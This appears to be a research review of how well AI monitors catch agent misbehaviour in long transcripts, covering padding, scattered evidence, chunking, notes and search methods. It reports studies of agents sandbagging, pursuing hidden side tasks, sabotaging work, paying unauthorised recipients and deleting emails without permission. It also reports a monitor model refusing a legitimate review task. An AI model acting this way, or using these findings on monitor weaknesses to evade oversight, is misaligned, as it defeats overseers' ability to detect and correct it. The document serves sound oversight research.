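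Martin and Roger think the gain on planted commands suggests that models could do better on long transcripts, but they suspect the training mostly made the model more alert to commands that looked out of place. The experiments were small and used one older model, so they are weak evidence about what a developer could achieve by training its own newest model as a monitor. They are better evidence that a monitor trained to catch one kind of planted attack can score much higher on a test made of similar attacks while hardly improving at catching others.

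### Whether padded transcripts are realistic

Joined transcripts are artificial because the agent finishes one project and abruptly starts another, which seldom happens in real sessions. A monitor might treat the join itself as a signal. The planted commands avoid this problem because they sit inside a single session, but they are unrelated to the work around them, which ought to make them easier to spot. Recall fell with length in both tests, so neither flaw alone can easily explain the result. However, the harmless sessions all came from Martin and Roger's own work, and a company's agents may produce a different mix of activity.

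Long context can cause trouble even when it is relevant to the task. *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026) tested an agent, not a monitor, on a code audit with a fixed set of checks. Codex running GPT-5.4 mini passed eight of ten runs with about 11,000 characters of context, and three of ten with about 299,000 characters of task-relevant material. Ten runs per condition are too few to measure the drop precisely, but the result doesn't support the idea that a monitor would be reliable on a long transcript if everything in it belonged to one project.

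A more serious objection is that padding lengthens the transcript without adding evidence, while an agent that misbehaves throughout a long run keeps leaving more evidence. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), agents carried out a hidden side task along with their main one, and their misbehaviour generally became easier to detect in longer runs, apparently because it was harder to keep concealing. This is compatible with the padding result because the two apply to different cases. Padded tests suit a single bad act in a long and otherwise honest session, including one by an agent that waits for an opportunity, but they underestimate how easily a monitor would detect an agent that repeatedly reveals its misbehaviour.

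### Calibration and yes-or-no answers

Yes-or-no verdicts don't show whether a monitor misses more bad runs in long transcripts because its scores are lower overall or because it can no longer tell bad runs from harmless ones. Suppose a monitor gives suspicion scores from 0 to 100 and answers yes above 50. On short transcripts, bad runs score about 80 and harmless ones about 10. On long transcripts, bad runs score about 45 and harmless ones about 5. Its recall would fall sharply, but its scores would still separate bad runs from harmless ones perfectly, and lowering the threshold to 30 would restore its recall. If both kinds of run instead scored about 20 on long transcripts, no threshold would help.

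Martin and Roger collected only yes-or-no answers and did not measure the false positive rate precisely, so their results can't distinguish these two cases. They say that comparing one model across lengths is more reliable than comparing different models, since a model that flags 1.9% of clean transcripts has an advantage over one that flags 0.2%. An organisation that uses the same prompt and asks for yes-or-no answers would see a real drop, but the drop may overstate how much information the model loses.

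*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses a scoring method that would largely settle whether resetting the threshold can restore a monitor's recall on long transcripts. The paper has monitors rate suspicion from 1 to 10, averages the ratings over several samples, and compares recall at a threshold that flags fewer than 10% of harmless transcripts. Flagging 10% would be far too many for most organisations, but the method works with any limit. A tester could set the threshold separately for each transcript length. If recall recovers, the organisation can use different thresholds for long and short transcripts, and if it doesn't, the monitor needs a different way of reading or a better model.

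Pramod and colleagues also record when the monitor first raises an alarm. They give credit only if the alarm comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of its harmful goal. The same rule would improve tests of repeated checking. Without it, a false alarm during 500,000 tokens of honest work would count as catching an action the agent had not yet taken.

### Newer models

All three models have successors, and the jump in GraphWalks scores during 2026 suggests that the newer models handle long inputs much better. They probably miss fewer planted actions too, but how many fewer is uncertain, because GraphWalks doesn't test whether a model notices something unprompted. Good results on short transcripts aren't enough to tell either, as the longer sessions in *The Oversight Gap* showed.

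Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Part of their benchmark uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The monitor reads only what came before the objection and has to identify the decision that the user should have checked. When reading the sessions directly, no model scored above 0.59 out of 1 on any of three measures of whether it had found the decision and the evidence for it. Newer models therefore still overlook much of what matters to users in real sessions. The result doesn't show whether the drop with padding has shrunk, because the task is different and often a matter of judgement, and the test doesn't isolate length.

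Organisations also don't always use the newest model as a monitor. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had moved its full-transcript monitor to Opus 4.8, but the monitor that reads only the agent's output still ran on Opus 4.6. The tests on Opus 4.6 may therefore still describe some monitors in use. Any organisation that changes its monitor's model or prompt should repeat the padding test before relying on the old recall figures.

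### Short actions and scattered ones

Every bad action in Martin and Roger's tests occupied a short stretch of the transcript. Padding moved that stretch further from the beginning or end without splitting it up. The tests therefore measure whether a monitor notices concentrated misbehaviour in a long transcript, but provide little evidence about whether it can connect information from distant passages. Martin and Roger suggest that attacks spread over the whole transcript could be even harder to detect.

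The earlier calculation for the hotel migration gives an idea of how much harder. A monitor that noticed each of the four facts with probability 0.95 had a 65% chance of detection. If it noticed each fact only as often as Anthropic's monitor without reasoning caught its test cases behind 200,000 tokens of padding, and still connected them with probability 0.8, the chance would be

0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

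This estimate again assumes that noticing one fact doesn't affect the chance of noticing the others. It may still be too high, because the test cases contained an action that was harmful in itself, while each of the four facts in the migration looks ordinary and is easier to miss.

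## Testing for misbehaviour spread over many steps

The 17% estimate for the hotel migration comes from multiplying assumed probabilities. To measure the real figure, the company would have to plant similar chains of events in long transcripts and count how often its monitor catches them. It could not tell from that count alone whether the misses were failures of retrieval or of integration.

### Separating the two failures

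The company can tell these failures apart by testing the same monitor under three conditions. Suppose it builds 100 transcripts of about 600,000 tokens, each with four passages that together reveal misconduct. The results below are invented.

| What the monitor receives | What counts as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The full transcript and the usual prompt | It flags the misconduct | 60% |
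| Only the four relevant passages and the usual prompt | It flags the misconduct | 95% |
| The full transcript and a direct question about each passage | It answers all four correctly | 94% |

The monitor caught the misconduct in only 60 of the 100 cases when given the full transcript. It failed 5 cases when given just the relevant passages, and 6 when given the full transcript with questions that told it what to look for. It therefore passed both of these tests in at least 89 cases. So in at least 29 of its 40 misses, it could find the facts and could recognise the misconduct once they were put together, but failed to combine them itself across a long text.

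If the monitor had answered all the questions in only 62 cases, retrieval would be the likely cause. If it had caught only 63% from the relevant passages, it would be failing to recognise this kind of misconduct even in a page of text, so length would not be the main problem. The monitor would need a clearer prompt or a more capable model.

The company should count a transcript as correct only if the monitor answers all four questions correctly. A monitor that gets each question right 94% of the time, independently, gets all four right in only 78% of transcripts (0.94⁴). The company should also ask each question in a separate run, since asking who can read account 9026 reveals that the account matters.

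Every bad transcript also needs a harmless version that differs in one fact, for example with batch-04 holding room prices instead of guest records. The harmless versions matter most when the monitor sees only the relevant passages, because it could flag those passages simply because they were selected.

Cutting a transcript down to four passages removes both its length and its distracting content. The company can separate the two effects by replacing the rest of the transcript with blanks instead of cutting it, as Du and colleagues did. If the monitor still catches 95% with the blanks, its difficulty is picking out the evidence, not the distance between passages.

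### Four kinds of scattered evidence

None of the studies described below ran all three conditions. The closest is a workshop paper, *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven Claude models as monitors on transcripts of an agent that reads a user's emails, works out what the user owes each friend and pays them. The monitor saw the agent's tool calls and their results but not its reasoning, and rated its suspicion from 1 to 5. The original transcripts were about 20,000 to 30,000 tokens long. The researchers lengthened them with harmless email and file searches, some of them to more than 50,000 tokens. They also planted four kinds of violation.

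| Kind | Example | What the monitor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The user asks to pay jake.thompson, and the agent pays jake.thompsom. | Find the authorised name and compare it |
| Tracking | The user asks to pay the Logistics Lead. A file says that this is Jake, but the agent pays Olivia. | Follow the role to a person |
| Aggregation | In place of one prohibited transfer of $9,500, the agent makes three of $3,100. | Add up separate payments |
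| Constraints | The user allows payments only for the resort, and the agent spends $500 from the dining budget. | Check an action against a restriction |

They placed the violations at the beginning, middle or end, made 20 transcripts for each combination of length and position, and gave each one a harmless twin. Their main measure is the suspicion gap:

suspicion gap = average score of bad transcripts − average score of harmless ones

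If bad transcripts average 4.0 and harmless ones 1.5, the gap is 2.5. If both average 3.2, the gap is zero and the scores don't distinguish them on average, even though the monitor rates both as suspicious.

With a general prompt to look for suspicious behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept a reasonable gap between its scores for bad and harmless transcripts on shorter retrieval and aggregation transcripts. Above 50,000 tokens, the gap almost disappeared. Yang and colleagues call this paranoia, because beyond about 30,000 tokens harmless transcripts could score higher than bad ones. Martin and Roger's monitors, by contrast, returned "false" on long transcripts that contained obvious attacks. Testers therefore can't assume that length will always lead to false alarms or always lead to missed attacks.

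For tracking and constraints, the gap was small at every length, so length can't be the main explanation. The main explanation may be the general prompt, which included the instruction that "Actions without explicit authorizations are not suspicious" unless the agent shared sensitive information externally or used it for some other nefarious purpose. A monitor that followed this instruction could reasonably have judged a payment to the wrong friend not suspicious.

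The aggregation result is also less clear than it appears. Padding makes up only 6% of the longest aggregation transcripts, compared with 53% to 58% for the other three kinds. The aggregation transcripts are long mostly for other reasons, which may also have made them harder in other ways.

The suspicion gap is a rough measure because it compares average scores. A monitor that gives half the bad transcripts a 5 and everything else a 1 has a gap of 2 but misses half the misconduct. A monitor that gives every bad transcript a 2 and every harmless one a 1 has a gap of only 1, but a threshold between those scores would separate the bad transcripts from the harmless ones perfectly.

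### The ledger and what it changed

Yang and colleagues then split the monitor's job between two models. The first, given the neutral role of a log parser, reads the whole transcript and fills in a ledger, a short structured list of relevant facts. In the tracking example, the ledger would record that the role is Logistics Lead, that this role refers to Jake, and that the actual recipient is Olivia. The second model reads only the ledger and gives the suspicion score.

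With Sonnet 4.5, this brought the gap above 1.5 for most of the four kinds, even in transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens. All seven models improved on constraints, but Claude Haiku 3.5, the weakest, gained little on the harder kinds.

The neutral wording also stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from refusing the task. With the general prompt, it refused to give a verdict on 80% to 100% of the aggregation transcripts, depending on length, apparently because it misclassified the review as a request to help with money laundering. This failure doesn't show whether a monitor can retrieve or integrate evidence, so testers should count refusals separately from low scores.

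However, a neutral ledger can omit facts that the judge needs. The aggregation ledger was accurate, but it contained only a category, a count and a list of payments. The entry "three payments of $3,100" did not show that the user had prohibited a larger transfer, and in some cases the judge gave a low score.

The ledgers for the other three kinds ended with a pass or fail verdict. The first model therefore did most of the judging, and the second mainly turned the verdict into a number. Its instructions assigned 1 to a clear pass and 4 or 5 to a clear fail. If it used only 1 and 4, the gap would equal

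3 × (recall − false positive rate)

A gap of 1.5 would then mean that recall exceeded the false positive rate by 50 percentage points, for example with 70% recall and a 20% false positive rate. That would be a big improvement on zero but nowhere near good enough for an organisation with thousands of harmless transcripts.

A more basic weakness of the comparison is that each ledger prompt named the exact check to make, such as verifying the recipient or quoting the user's restriction, while the general monitor had to work out what to check. The ledger monitor's task was closer to answering direct questions about the full transcript. Its success suggests that the models could find and compare the facts once they were told which ones mattered, which fits a failure of integration. But the experiment doesn't show that writing a ledger helped, because a single model given the full transcript and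 the same instruction might have done just as well.

The seven models came from the Claude 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families, and the minimum length for the longest group of transcripts was a twelfth of the hotel migration's length. The results are therefore weak evidence of how Fable 5.2 would perform on a long coding session, but the violations and their harmless versions are easy to reuse in a new test.

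### Finding the responsible step

A monitor can flag the right transcript for the wrong reason, so asking it which step caused the harm is a stricter test. A correct answer also saves a human reviewer from searching hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Early results were poor. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collected 148 transcripts in which experts had marked 841 errors. The web-research transcripts averaged 287,000 tokens and the coding ones 617,000, as counted by OpenAI's tokenizer. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% for identifying both the location and the type of an error.

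A newer result suggests that most of these errors were not spread over many steps. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 read the same transcripts, and it scored 14.6% on research and 1.4% on coding. When their system used the same model to assess each step separately, along with some checks of the whole run, the scores rose to 61.6% and 63.8%. They work for Deepchecks, which has an interest in the result, and they also report inconsistent labels in the benchmark. But such a large gain would be hard to explain if most errors became visible only when a reader combined distant passages. About 42% of the labelled errors are badly formatted output or failures to follow an instruction.

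Low scores also need to be compared with blind guessing. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), GPT-4o, now an old model, received basic details of each step in 143 of these transcripts and never named exactly the right step. Always guessing the middle step would have been right 10% of the time on research transcripts and 3% on coding transcripts.

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) sets a task that depends much more on integration. The model has to find the critical error, which is the earliest step where acting correctly from then on would have turned failure into success. To do this, it has to work out what each mistake led to. Suppose the agent in the hotel migration also misread a date column early on but corrected the mistake, and misspelled a label that no later step used. It then saved the copy of the guest table, moved it to the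 contractors' account and gave a false report. Moving the copy is the critical error. To identify it, a monitor has to establish that the agent corrected the first mistake, that the misspelling had no effect, that saving the copy was sensible and that the false report came after the harm.

Failed runs contain many mistakes besides the critical one. In 50 failed runs that Qi and colleagues examined closely, annotators found 381 mistakes, or nearly eight per run. Only one per run was critical. The agents had repaired 62% of the others, and another 7% had no effect on anything later. A monitor that reports the first mistake it finds will therefore usually fail to identify the critical one.

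Qi and colleagues tested seven models on 869 failed runs from seven sets. The hardest set has long coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro that average 120 steps. An answer counted only if it named the exact step.

| Model or system | Average over seven sets | Long coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.3% | 17.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.4% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.0% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.7% | 17.4% |
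| GLM-5.1 | 25.6% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.0% | 10.5% |
| TrajDebug, using Qwen3-235B | 34.1% | 24.4% |

Their own system, TrajDebug, makes the model quote both the mistaken step and whatever that step contradicts, then checks whether the agent later repaired the mistake and whether it still affected the outcome. Removing the check on what became of each mistake lowered accuracy on the long coding runs from 24.4% to 16.3%, slightly below the same model with a plain prompt. That supports the view that following consequences is the difficult part, but the drop amounts to only seven of the 86 long coding runs.

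The plain prompts also cut off transcripts that were too long. Some scores on long runs may therefore be low because the models never received the full transcript, and the table probably understates what a model with a million-token window could do.

Requiring a model to name the exact step may be stricter than a reviewer needs. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, asked six leading models to find the first mistake in real agent runs. On failed coding runs, GPT-5.5 named the exact step 21.9% of the time but came within three steps 48.7% of the time, so a reviewer who started from its answer would often be near the mistake.

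In one study, about 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point, because the failure built up through several weak decisions. Tests that ask for one responsible step leave out these runs, which are the failures that most resemble misbehaviour spread over many steps. Even a perfect score on such tests would therefore leave an important part of the problem untested.

### How good detection is without the location

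Models do better when they only have to say whether something went wrong, but the usual scores can overstate how well they do. Rahman and colleagues report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged runs that had failed. The best F1 was 69.9 for coding and 88.2 for computer use. In their sample, 51% of the coding runs and 75% of the computer-use runs had failed, so a monitor that flagged every run would have scored 67.5 and 85.7.

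At the settings tested, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.6 would be much use as an alarm for failed coding runs. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed runs, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 55% of the sound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of the sound runs but caught just 32% of the failed ones.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers mistakes with serious consequences that agents make without an attacker's involvement, such as sending private notes to the wrong person after failing to confirm the recipient. The main test used 536 synthetic runs, and trained people did the same tasks for comparison. The location score below requires the right type of mistake, from a list of twelve, and a position within three steps of the correct one.

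| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the run is unsafe | 80.3 | 91.0 |
| Find the risky steps and name the type | 36.7 | 73.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best detection score. Its results imply that it flagged about 350 of 400 unsafe runs and 33 of 136 safe ones, for 88% recall and a 24% false positive rate. That is good for a research benchmark, but at a company with mostly harmless traffic, the false positives would overwhelm reviewers.

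The location scores are weak even though the scoring is lenient. HINTBench runs average 24 steps, so a margin of three steps either way covers more than a quarter of a typical run. Having to name the type of mistake accounts for part of the difficulty, but even when the type didn't matter, models scored about 60, while people scored about 90.

When Wang and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 reason more, its detection score fell from 79.1 without reasoning to 75.3 with the largest reasoning allowance, and its location scores hardly changed.

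They also cut off unsafe runs right after the first risky action and mixed them with partial safe runs. On this set, the best detection score was only 64.4, and the general models tended to call the runs safe. The mix of cases differed from the main test, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, the result complicates the case for checking a transcript repeatedly as it grows, because the evidence needed to recognise a subtle mistake may not have appeared yet.

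### Harm that no single instruction reveals

A person can also spread harm across steps on purpose, by splitting a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* tests whether a monitor can infer the overall aim from these requests, using 50 tasks in eight categories, including fraud and disinformation. The best monitors judged intentions correctly up to 86% of the time, but accuracy was much lower than when they saw the harmful request stated outright. Mixing in unrelated harmless requests reduced accuracy drastically. More capable models weren't reliably better monitors, and neither simple prompt changes nor combining several monitors helped consistently.

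Monitors did better overall in a larger, newer test by Pramod and colleagues, who built 1,165 runs from harmful and harmless sequences of requests, typically seven requests long. Monitors that judged the agent's actions gave a random harmful run a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one about 95% of the time. But every monitor tested was poor at timing its first alarm.

In one run, the agent commits to sending a password-stealing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The overall score gives as much credit for an alarm at message 1 as for one at either of those points, so a monitor can score well by reacting to the topic of the conversation without connecting the steps of the attack.

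Giving a monitor more of the transcript doesn't necessarily help it catch misbehaviour spread over many steps. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) studied agents that use ordinary tools in ordinary ways but drift away from what the user authorised. It first tested nine measures of individual steps, such as how uncertain a language model is about them. The best ranked a random bad case above a random harmless one 73.5% of the time. A model then rated each whole run on whether the agent had kept to its role, pursued the user's goal and based its actions on evidence. Those ratings did so 97% to 99% of the time.

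The same researchers designed many of the test cases around role, goal and evidence, so the second figure partly measures how well the ratings fit the researchers' own categories. In their other, more instructive comparison, three existing types of monitor caught almost none of the runs that looked consistent but relied on weak evidence or carried on after the task was complete. These monitors read one step, three steps or the full record, but none had an explicit statement of what the user had authorised, and reading more text didn't make up for that.

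Their own monitor had such a statement but also struggled where nothing in the environment showed whether the task was complete. On financial and medical questions, double-checking an answer and pretending to double-check it can look the same in the transcript. The monitor scored an F1 of 98 on desktop tasks with GPT-4o, but its median F1 across all combinations of model and task was 18.

### The missing benchmark

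No published benchmark appears to combine transcripts over 100,000 tokens with agent misbehaviour spread over steps that each look harmless. Some recent benchmarks meet part of this description. *AgentHazard* (2026) contains 2,653 cases in which plausible steps add up to harm, but it tests whether agents carry out those steps, not whether monitors notice. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains 1,140 naturally failed runs, averaging 156 steps, with the earliest responsible step labelled. At 1,700 tokens a step, the rate in everyday coding sessions, those runs would average about 265,000 tokens, but they are ordinary failures rather than misconduct.

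| Test | Typical length | What the monitor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| *Paranoid Monitors* | Up to just over 50,000 tokens | Payments the user did not authorise, some visible only across steps |
| *TRAIL* | 287,000 to 617,000 tokens on average | Ordinary errors, mostly visible in one step |
| *LongRCA Bench* | 156 steps on average | The origin of an ordinary failure |
| *HINTBench* | 24 steps on average | Mistakes with serious consequences |
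| *Beyond Suspicious Steps* | 8 steps on average | Drift from the authorised task |

An organisation can build a small version of the missing test from its own sessions. It can take a long, harmless transcript in which the user set a real restriction, then change a few details that are far apart so that the agent breaks the restriction without any single step looking wrong. Changing one of those details back produces a matching harmless transcript.

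The organisation should then show the monitor each altered passage alone, mixed with similar passages from untouched sessions. If the monitor flags the altered passages more often, the misconduct is not really spread over many steps, and a high score on the full transcript could come from recognising one suspicious line.

At Fable 5.2's price, reading 100 bad transcripts of 600,000 tokens and their twins once would cost $960, not counting output. Asking four separate questions about each bad transcript would add $1,920 without a discount for repeated text. Reading only the relevant passages would cost almost nothing. Paying people to write 100 convincing cases would probably cost far more than running the models.

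## Choosing how the monitor reads: whole, in pieces or through notes

In most of the tests described so far, the monitor read the whole transcript in one input. An organisation can also split the transcript, have a model take notes on it, or store it as a file for the monitor to search. The table shows the estimated cost of each method for a million-token transcript at Fable 5.2's price, excluding output.

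| Method | What it preserves | What it loses | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full pass | All the text, in order | Reliable attention to every part | $8 |
| 50 separate chunks | Close attention to each stretch | Links between chunks | About $9 |
| 100 full passes as the run grows | All the earlier text, and a fresh look at recent actions | Attention to what happened long before | About $400 |
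| Notes carried forward over 100 steps | Details that looked important at the time | Details that become important later | About $12 |
| Search with tools or code | All the text, on demand | Anything the monitor doesn't think to look for | Varies widely |

The chunk figure assumes 50 chunks of 20,000 tokens, each sent with a 2,000-token prompt. The notes figure assumes that the model reads 10,000 new tokens and 5,000 tokens of notes at each step. The figure for repeated passes is the earlier estimate for 100 checks.

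### Separate chunks

In chunked reading, the monitor judges each piece of the transcript in a separate request, and the highest suspicion score usually becomes the score for the whole transcript. A small experiment compared this with a single full pass on 553 transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens from METR's MALT collection. Of these, 293 were harmless. In the other 260, the agent sandbagged, broadly meaning it held back from doing the task properly. Most of these agents had instructions to sandbag, and the experimenters removed those instructions from the transcripts.

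The monitor was GPT-4.1 mini, which accepts a million tokens. It gave suspicion scores from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 50. In the chunked version it read 20 messages at a time.

| What the agent did | Share of the full pass's misses that the chunks caught |
|---|---|
| Solved only part of the problem | About 93% |
| Imitated a weaker model | About 86% |
| Refused | About 45% |
| Sabotaged the task | Slight gain |
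| Reasoned about things the task did not require | None (both methods missed all 53) |
| Gave up although it could have continued | None (both methods missed all 17) |

When the monitor read in chunks, it missed only one bad transcript that it caught in a full pass. It also raised no false alarms on the harmless transcripts, so the advantage of chunking didn't come from flagging transcripts indiscriminately.

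The experimenters suspect that the three largest gains came where the evidence sat in one stretch of the transcript, but they did not measure this. In the last two categories, the monitor gave scores near zero with either method, so it apparently did not recognise the behaviour even when it had little text to read. The project took 30 hours and covered only one chunk size and one small model, which is now outdated. A current model would probably miss less when reading the whole transcript at once and therefore gain less from chunks.

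False alarms add up over chunks as they do over repeated checks. With a 1% false positive rate on each of 50 chunks and independent errors, the chance that the monitor flags a harmless transcript is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole transcript at 1%, the monitor could flag only about one in 5,000 harmless chunks. The 39% figure is probably an overestimate, since an agent with a harmless but odd habit may trigger several alarms in the same transcript.

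Splitting a transcript into chunks also separates related evidence. Two clues placed at random among 50 chunks land in the same chunk only 2% of the time. Overlapping each chunk with half of the next raises this to about 3% but nearly doubles the number of tokens the monitor reads. Checking every pair of chunks would bring any two clues together, but it takes 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 comparisons, which use 49 million tokens and cost $392. With a 1% false positive rate on each comparison, the monitor would also flag almost every harmless transcript.

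If the hotel company split its 600,000-token migration transcript into six equal chunks, the four important passages would fall into four different chunks. Copying the user's instructions into every chunk would help, because the monitor would then read the rule about account 9026 in the same chunk as the move that broke it. But that chunk still wouldn't show that batch-04 held guest records, because the agent saved that copy in an earlier one.

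*ChunkRank* (2026) measured a loss of this kind on short documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered questions either from whole documents or from chunks, using the answer from the first chunk that gave one. On two sets of questions that need a single fact, the methods scored within two points of each other. On questions that combine several facts, whole documents scored 55.1 and chunks 34.6. The documents for these multi-fact questions averaged only 1,300 tokens, and the researchers deliberately cut them into 256-token pieces. The gap therefore has little to do with length. It comes from separating the evidence, and perhaps from the crude way of choosing an answer.

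Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, express the performance of a chunked system as a product of three shares:

share of the ideal score = what survives splitting × what survives combining × what survives errors within chunks

With invented values of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95, the system keeps 43% of the ideal score. Even a model that made no mistakes within chunks would raise this only to 45%, because losing the links between chunks halves the score. Xu and colleagues call this the silo effect. In the opposite case, which they call brain fog, a single model performs so poorly on a long input that splitting it is worthwhile.

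What each chunk returns matters too. To find the second-smallest number in a long list, each chunk has to return its two smallest numbers, since the two smallest in the whole list might be in the same chunk. A monitor checking a $500 spending limit should have each chunk return the amount spent rather than a verdict, because the total can exceed $500 even if no chunk contains more than $100 of spending.

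Xu and colleagues also prove that, beyond some length, reading the input in chunks must outperform reading it whole if a single model's loss grows faster than the input length and the loss per chunk stays bounded. The second assumption is doubtful when misbehaviour is spread across chunks, because a system can read every chunk perfectly and still miss the misbehaviour.

### Notes and summaries

Notes can bring facts from distant parts of a transcript together in a short input, but a model has to decide what to write down before it knows what will matter. *KVMem* (2026) explains why this cannot always work. If two different histories produce the same summary, a model cannot use the summary alone to answer a question about how they differ. In the hotel migration, the note "saved a copy before changing a table's format" could describe either guest records or room prices, but the later move would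 be a violation only if the table held guest records.

Summaries can omit the facts a monitor needs most, such as restrictions the user placed on the agent. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the summaries that agents use when their context fills up. They told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. It deleted nothing before its context was summarised, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the restriction.

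In a larger test, they inserted restrictions and preferences into records of about 100,000 tokens. The summaries kept 17% of them on average. Some methods kept about 90% in 10,000-token records, but the share fell as records grew. No method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 restrictions that occurred naturally in coding tasks.

A separate step that extracted the restrictions and attached them to the summary kept over 90% of them in all three controlled settings. Asking the summariser to preserve them helped less, and kept under 40% in the hardest setting. These percentages may not apply to monitors, because a monitor's notes serve a different purpose from an agent's. But a monitor can easily use the same remedy by copying the user's restrictions word for word into a separate list.

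A monitor whose notes include entry numbers also has an advantage over the agent, because it can go back to the full log. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever an agent's summary discards never reaches the agent's model again in that session.

In 2025, Anthropic used layered summaries to check how customers were using Claude to operate computers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes two stages. A model first reduces each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a summary of a few hundred. It then summarises hundreds of these summaries together and cites the most relevant interactions for a person to check. The second stage can expose a click farm, where each click on an advertisement looks like ordinary website testing but thousands of them amount to fraud. The system also flagged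 attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its list of harms did not explicitly cover.

Anthropic's staff compared the first-stage summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough. These figures are high for a model that is now old. However, the staff checked each summary against a single interaction, and a detail that looks unimportant in one interaction can be decisive when read alongside another. For example, they might well have passed a summary that left out the name batch-04.

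*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) compared monitoring based on summaries of this kind with judging the agent at every step. The summary-based monitor caught more malicious tasks, especially with the stronger of two Claude models. Detection was measured only on malicious tasks, so some of the gain could have come from flagging more runs overall, including harmless ones.

Another approach is to pass on excerpts instead of summaries. One monitor picks out suspicious passages, and a second judges them without seeing the rest. In coding tests with GPT-4.1 mini, this raised recall at a 1% false positive rate by 16.8 percentage points over the next-best method. It did less well in longer office-style tasks because the first monitor often misclassified the harmful side task as innocent and left out the worst passages. Like the ledger and the recitation method described earlier,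 this approach depends on the first reader picking out what matters.

### Letting the monitor search the record

Some questions about a transcript need no language model. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) describes ProcGrep, a tool that runs queries over an agent's recorded actions. It gave exact answers about how many files an agent had read, which actions followed a particular event, and which actions never happened. Such queries could show whether an agent ran its tests after its last change, wherever the two events appear in the record.

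Other questions require both code and judgement. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) combines the two by storing the long input as a variable in a Python program. The main model first sees only details such as the text's length and a short opening extract. It then writes code that might split the text at every tool call, send each piece to a second model with a question, and save the answers. The program runs the code but returns only a short part of the output, which keeps the main model's own context small. The main model keeps writing code until it has an answer.

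In the hotel migration, a monitor could take account 9026 from the user's rule, search for the number and find the files sent to it. It could then search for batch-04 and find that the agent had copied it from the guest table. These two searches would connect passages 446,000 tokens apart. The search would fail if the agent had renamed the file, unless the monitor followed the renaming.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5. The first benchmark below is a 50-question part of Oolong, the counting test described earlier. Oolong-Pairs has only 20 questions, which are about pairs of entries, such as which users share certain properties. Answering a BrowseComp-Plus question requires several documents out of a thousand.

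| Method | Oolong, 131,000 tokens | Oolong-Pairs, 32,000 tokens | BrowseComp-Plus, 6 to 11 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading directly | 44.0 | 0.1 | Too long |
| Summarising along the way | 46.0 | 0.1 | 70.5 |
| Code without calls to a second model | 36.0 | 43.9 | 88.0 |
| Recursive Language Model | 56.0 | 58.0 | 91.3 |

The summaries came from a much smaller model, which may explain part of their low scores. The gain on Oolong-Pairs is still striking. A thousand entries make 499,500 pairs, but the program can have the second model label each entry only once and then compare the labels itself. Letting the second model write and run its own programs, to a depth of three levels, raised the score to 76.0.

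More levels of calls don't help every model. On Oolong, Qwen3-Coder scored 48.0 with one level and 26.0 with two, because it and the models it called often wrote faulty code. Costs are also unpredictable. With GPT-5, an Oolong question cost an average of $0.43 with this method and $0.14 when the model read directly, and a few runs cost far more than the average.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), a small reproduction with 20 questions per condition, casts more doubt on the method. DeepSeek v3.2's score on Oolong rose from 0 to 42.1, but it had scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so much of the gain may come from better formatting. Kimi K2's score fell from 86.6 to 60.0. The method also lowered both models' scores on a simple needle test, from 100% to 85% and 90%, and DeepSeek took 89 seconds instead of under 4. In one deeper run, it ignored the text it was supposed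 to search and listed the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics.

Training may fix some of this. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) trained a small model to use the recursive method on short inputs, and the model then worked on inputs 2 to 64 times as long. It needed only code for GraphWalks and for tasks such as finding the second poem about tapirs, but it still had to call a second model for Oolong. In the experiment closest to monitoring, the model was trained to find tweets that express a given opinion and then tested on finding errors in language model transcripts. The recursive method transferred better than the alternatives, although the collection held only 300 documents and the model was told what to look for.

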